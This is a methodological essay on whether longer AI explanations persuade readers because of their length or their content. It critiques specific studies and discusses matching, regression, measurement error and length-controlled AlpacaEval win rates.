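Maehigashi and Yamada conclude that extra length stops mattering at about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words, but the evidence for that exact point is thin. They report no difference between 50 and 100 characters, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 50 and 300, and the published abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes to show how large a difference they could have missed. The plateau may occur because readers treat any text above a certain size as long enough, or because the first few sentences contain all the reasons that matter to them. Choosing a route is also a matter of preference with no wrong answers, so the task can't show whether longer explanations lead people to accept mistakes.

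### A medium-length advantage from 15 items

The medium-length advantage in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* comes from a task with right and wrong answers. The study's 24 participants judged 15 GPT-5 responses to critical-thinking questions. Eight were correct. In the other seven, the researchers planted an error by changing the final conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact. The responses were 42 to 150 words long, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by word count afterwards.

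The paper gives the estimated probability of a correct judgment at each length. Subtracting the figures for wrong responses from 100% gives the rate at which people accepted them, and the earlier formulas then give d' and c. These last two columns are again own arithmetic, not published results:

| Length | Accepted right responses | Accepted wrong responses | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 75.5% | −0.12 | −0.63 |
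| Medium | 81.1% | 45.8% | 0.99 | −0.39 |
| Long | 79.5% | 69.3% | 0.32 | −0.66 |

Taken at face value, the results show that people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when responses were short, could do so fairly well when they were medium-length, and lost most of that ability when they were long.

A few unusual items could produce the same pattern. Seven wrong responses spread evenly over three lengths would give two or three per length. Suppose the medium third had two, and one contradicted its own reasoning so plainly that 84% of people rejected it, while only 25% rejected the other. The average would be about 54%, as in the study. Without the obvious one, the medium responses would look like the short ones, and d' would fall from 0.99 to about 0.2. There may also have been few right responses among the long ones, since the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate of right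 responses runs from 54% to 93% for long responses, compared with 72% to 88% for medium ones.

Each question also came with only one response, so comparing lengths means comparing different questions. Giving each question its own baseline in the statistical model can't fully prevent differences in difficulty from being mistaken for effects of length, although the researchers write that it does. The model can only use the spread among a handful of questions to estimate how much of the difference is due to chance, and the data can't show whether the questions with short responses happened to be harder.

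Two details make explanations based on difficulty quite plausible. The shortest response had 42 words and the median one, in the medium third, had 70, so every short response was within 28 words of a medium one. That seems a small difference to produce such a large jump in d'. The negative d' for short responses is also hard to attribute to length. A short text can give readers too little information to judge, but that should bring d' to zero rather than make wrong conclusions more convincing than right ones. Chance could explain a value this close to zero, and so could wrong conclusions that happened to sound appealing, as in the study by Kim and colleagues.

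The researchers acknowledge part of the problem. They recommend that future studies compare responses of, for example, 50, 100 and 150 words while "maintaining consistent information content".

### Matching, stratifying and regression

When a study has already finished, researchers can still count the claims in each explanation and try to adjust for them.

Matching compares long and short explanations that make the same number of claims. Ideally they also answer the same question, but holding the question fixed can introduce other differences. The main comparison in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* was between concise answers to some questions and wordy answers to others, so a further analysis used answers by 14 models to the same set of questions. The concise answers still scored 6 to 16 points higher across five datasets on recall, which measures how much of the reference answer a response contains.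 But the concise and wordy answers in this analysis could come from different models, so recall may have differed because weaker models were wordier.

Matching explanations on the number of claims removes only the crudest difference in content. Two explanations with five claims each may still make quite different claims, so the match doesn't meet the same-claims standard.

Stratification sorts the explanations into bands by number of claims, compares long and short ones within each band, and averages the results. Wide bands only partly separate length from content, because in a band of four to six claims, the longer texts will mostly have six. Narrow bands may contain only long texts or only short ones, which leaves nothing to compare.

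Regression uses all the texts at once:

confidence = starting level + B × claims + L × words + noise

B is the gain from one more claim at the same length, and L is the gain from one more word with the same number of claims. The model can estimate them separately only if the number of words doesn't rise at a fixed rate with the number of claims.

Suppose every claim takes exactly 20 words, and readers' average confidence is 60% after two claims, 66% after four and 72% after six. A gain of 3 points per claim fits these averages perfectly. So does a gain of 0.15 points per word, and so does any mixture of the two. No regression can choose between them, however many readers take part. If researchers then pad some of the texts, the explanations make different predictions:

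| Claims | Words | Only claims matter | Only words matter | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 80 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 6 | 120 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 2, padded | 80 | 60% | 66% | 63% |
| 4, padded | 120 | 66% | 72% | 69% |

The columns have the same first three rows and differ only for the padded texts. Comparing the padded two-claim text with the original gives the effect of 40 extra words, and comparing it with the four-claim text of the same length gives the effect of two extra claims.

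In real explanations, the number of words and the number of claims are rarely perfectly correlated, so a regression can estimate a separate effect for each. But if their correlation is 0.95, the estimates are about as precise as they would be with a tenth as many texts and no correlation. They also depend on the few texts that use unusually many or few words per claim, and those texts may differ in other ways. Models tend to ramble when they are unsure, so texts with more words per claim may also make vaguer claims or answer harder questions. The regression would then attribute the effects of these differences to length. Randomised padding avoids this because researchers add the extra words to texts chosen at random, regardless of how unsure the model was.

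### How counting errors make content look like length

Even when word and claim counts vary enough to separate their effects, the adjustment depends on the accuracy of the claim count, which is far less reliable than a word count. As a result, the adjustment tends to attribute some of the effect of content to length.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which rise together because hot weather increases both. In a simulation of 120 days, their correlation was 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's rough ratings of the heat instead reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant. The ratings captured only part of the variation in temperature, so the analysis attributed the rest of its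 effect to ice cream sales. Ice cream sales falsely appeared to matter in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

In a study of explanations, claims play the part of temperature and words the part of ice cream. Suppose confidence depends only on the number of claims. Without any adjustment, longer texts will still seem more persuasive because they contain more claims. If the counting errors are random, the share of this false length effect that survives the adjustment is:

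share remaining = (1 − reliability) ÷ (1 − reliability × r²)

Reliability is the share of the variation in the counts that reflects real differences in the number of claims. The correlation between words and the true number of claims is r. This formula follows from the ordinary regression equations and gives these results:

| Reliability of the claim count | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
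| 0.6 | 47% | 57% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 33% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 18% | 37% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose that, in an unadjusted comparison, confidence rises by 3 points for every 20 extra words, and the whole rise is due to the number of claims. If claims are measured with a reliability of 0.8, which many researchers would find acceptable, and the true number of claims has a correlation of 0.9 with length, the adjusted analysis would still attribute 1.7 of those points to the extra words.

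A larger study makes this worse because the bias stays the same size while the confidence interval narrows, so the false effect is more likely to reach significance. Westfall and Yarkoni show that the risk of a false positive rises with sample size and can approach 100%.

Better counting helps somewhat. Averaging two people's independent counts raises a reliability of 0.8 to about 0.89, which lowers the surviving share in the example from 57% to 40%. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error and allow for it. Neither remedy accounts for differences in the strength of claims. Even a perfect count is a noisy measure of supporting content, because it gives a decisive argument and a trivial remark the same weight.

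Random errors in counting claims tend to preserve a false length effect, so the two possible results of a regression are not equally informative. If length still seems to matter after adjusting for claims, the cause could be content that the adjustment missed. If the apparent length effect disappears after the adjustment, counting errors are less likely to be the reason. Even then, the interval around the length estimate has to be narrow enough to exclude an effect of interest.

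### Predicting a score at equal length

Developers who compare language models face a similar problem, and their best-known solution is a regression. In the AlpacaEval test, a model responds to 805 instructions, and a judge, itself a language model, compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's response.

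Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length shifts AlpacaEval win rates. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition. Prompting it to answer with as much detail as possible raised this to 64.3%, and prompting it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

Their correction predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

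log-odds of winning = model + length difference + instruction

The first term in the regression reflects how good the tested model is compared with the baseline, and the last term reflects how hard each instruction is. The middle term, for the difference in length, levels off when the difference is large, since 500 extra words probably don't matter ten times as much as 50. Dubois and colleagues then set the length difference to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions. With this adjustment, the baseline model scores 41.9% when concise and 51.6% when detailed, a much smaller range than before. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on responses, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the p-value for that improvement was 0.07.

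A length-controlled win rate is therefore a prediction about responses the model didn't write. It estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's, and the estimate depends on some assumptions.

Estimating the model's win rate at equal length requires some responses near the baseline's length, or at least some longer and some shorter. Suppose the model wins 60% of comparisons, and its responses are always longer by about the same large amount. A regression with no length effect fits these results and predicts a 60% win rate at equal length. A regression in which the extra length adds 0.6 to the log-odds of winning fits equally well but predicts 45%. The data cannot separate the effect of length from that of the model's quality, just as they could not separate length from claims in the 20-words-per-claim problem.

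*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a possible case. One training method made a model's responses 1,883 characters longer on average, and its length-controlled win rate looked disproportionately high compared with its results on another test. The paper points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for overlap in length, and suggests prompting such models for shorter or longer answers, which would supply the missing data instead of relying on a guess.

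Stratifying by length has the same weakness, more visibly. One proposed alternative to the regression averages two win rates, one for responses longer than the baseline's and one for shorter ones. If a model wrote only ten shorter responses, those ten would count as much as the other 795. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting a model's bad responses to a few characters, which left mostly good responses among those of normal length. This raised the stratified score by 40.8 points and the length-controlled score by 8.5.

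The correction also treats length as a nuisance variable. The regression includes no measure of content, so if the judge prefers longer responses because they contain more useful information, setting the lengths equal removes credit for that information along with any credit for padding. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) allows for this possibility by dividing a response's quality into desirability (for example, trustworthiness), which doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which does. Dubois and colleagues call the equal-length comparison a simplifying assumption.

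Researchers could use the same kind of regression to predict how confident readers would be if two AI systems gave explanations of equal length. But it would not show whether length or content had made the longer explanations more convincing.

### When the adjustment reverses the result

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) report in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* that adjusting for length reversed the order of two conditions. They studied systems that look up documents and base their answers on them. A model answered 50 questions under three prompts. The first asked for one short sentence, the second gave no guidance on length, and the third asked for detail with supporting facts. Another model call then scored each answer's faithfulness, the share of its claims that the retrieved documents support.

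To adjust for length, Levy and colleagues fitted a trend of faithfulness against the logarithm of length across all 150 answers. They subtracted the trend from each score and added back the overall average.

| Prompt | Average tokens | Faithfulness, raw | Faithfulness, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| Neutral | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Verbose | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

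Concise answers score 0.179 higher than verbose ones before the adjustment and 0.110 lower after it. Levy and colleagues conclude that verbose answers are better grounded for the amount they say, and that concise answers score higher before the adjustment simply because they contain fewer claims to check.

The definition of faithfulness makes that hard to accept. Faithfulness is the share of claims that the documents support, so adding claims doesn't by itself lower it. If the documents supported four out of five claims at every length, short and long answers would both have an expected score of 0.8. The raw drop means the extra claims had less support. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the tokens, and the verbose answers kept everything in the concise ones, the documents would support about 82% of the original claims but only about 61% of the added ones. The verbose answers would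 then contain nearly five times as many supported claims and about twelve times as many unsupported ones.

A developer can use the raw figures to estimate what share of claims will have support under each prompt. By that measure, the verbose prompt is clearly worse, and the neutral one looks at least as good as the concise one.

The adjusted figures estimate how the prompts would compare if they produced answers of the same length, but the prompts were meant to change length, and they did. The trend between length and faithfulness comes largely from the difference between the verbose answers and the rest, so subtracting it removes much of the prompts' effect. Length and faithfulness were almost unrelated within the concise answers (a correlation of −0.06) and within the neutral ones. Only the verbose answers showed a clear trend (−0.46). Adjusting the score for concise answers therefore means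 assuming that they would have been less faithful if they were longer, even though that trend hardly appears among them.

A study of readers' confidence could produce the same kind of reversal. If long explanations raise confidence by eight points but the difference after adjusting for length is −2, the eight-point difference is the better guide to what users will experience. The −2 would estimate the effect of prompting for long explanations apart from the added length, and it would be of little use unless some of those prompts had also produced short texts.
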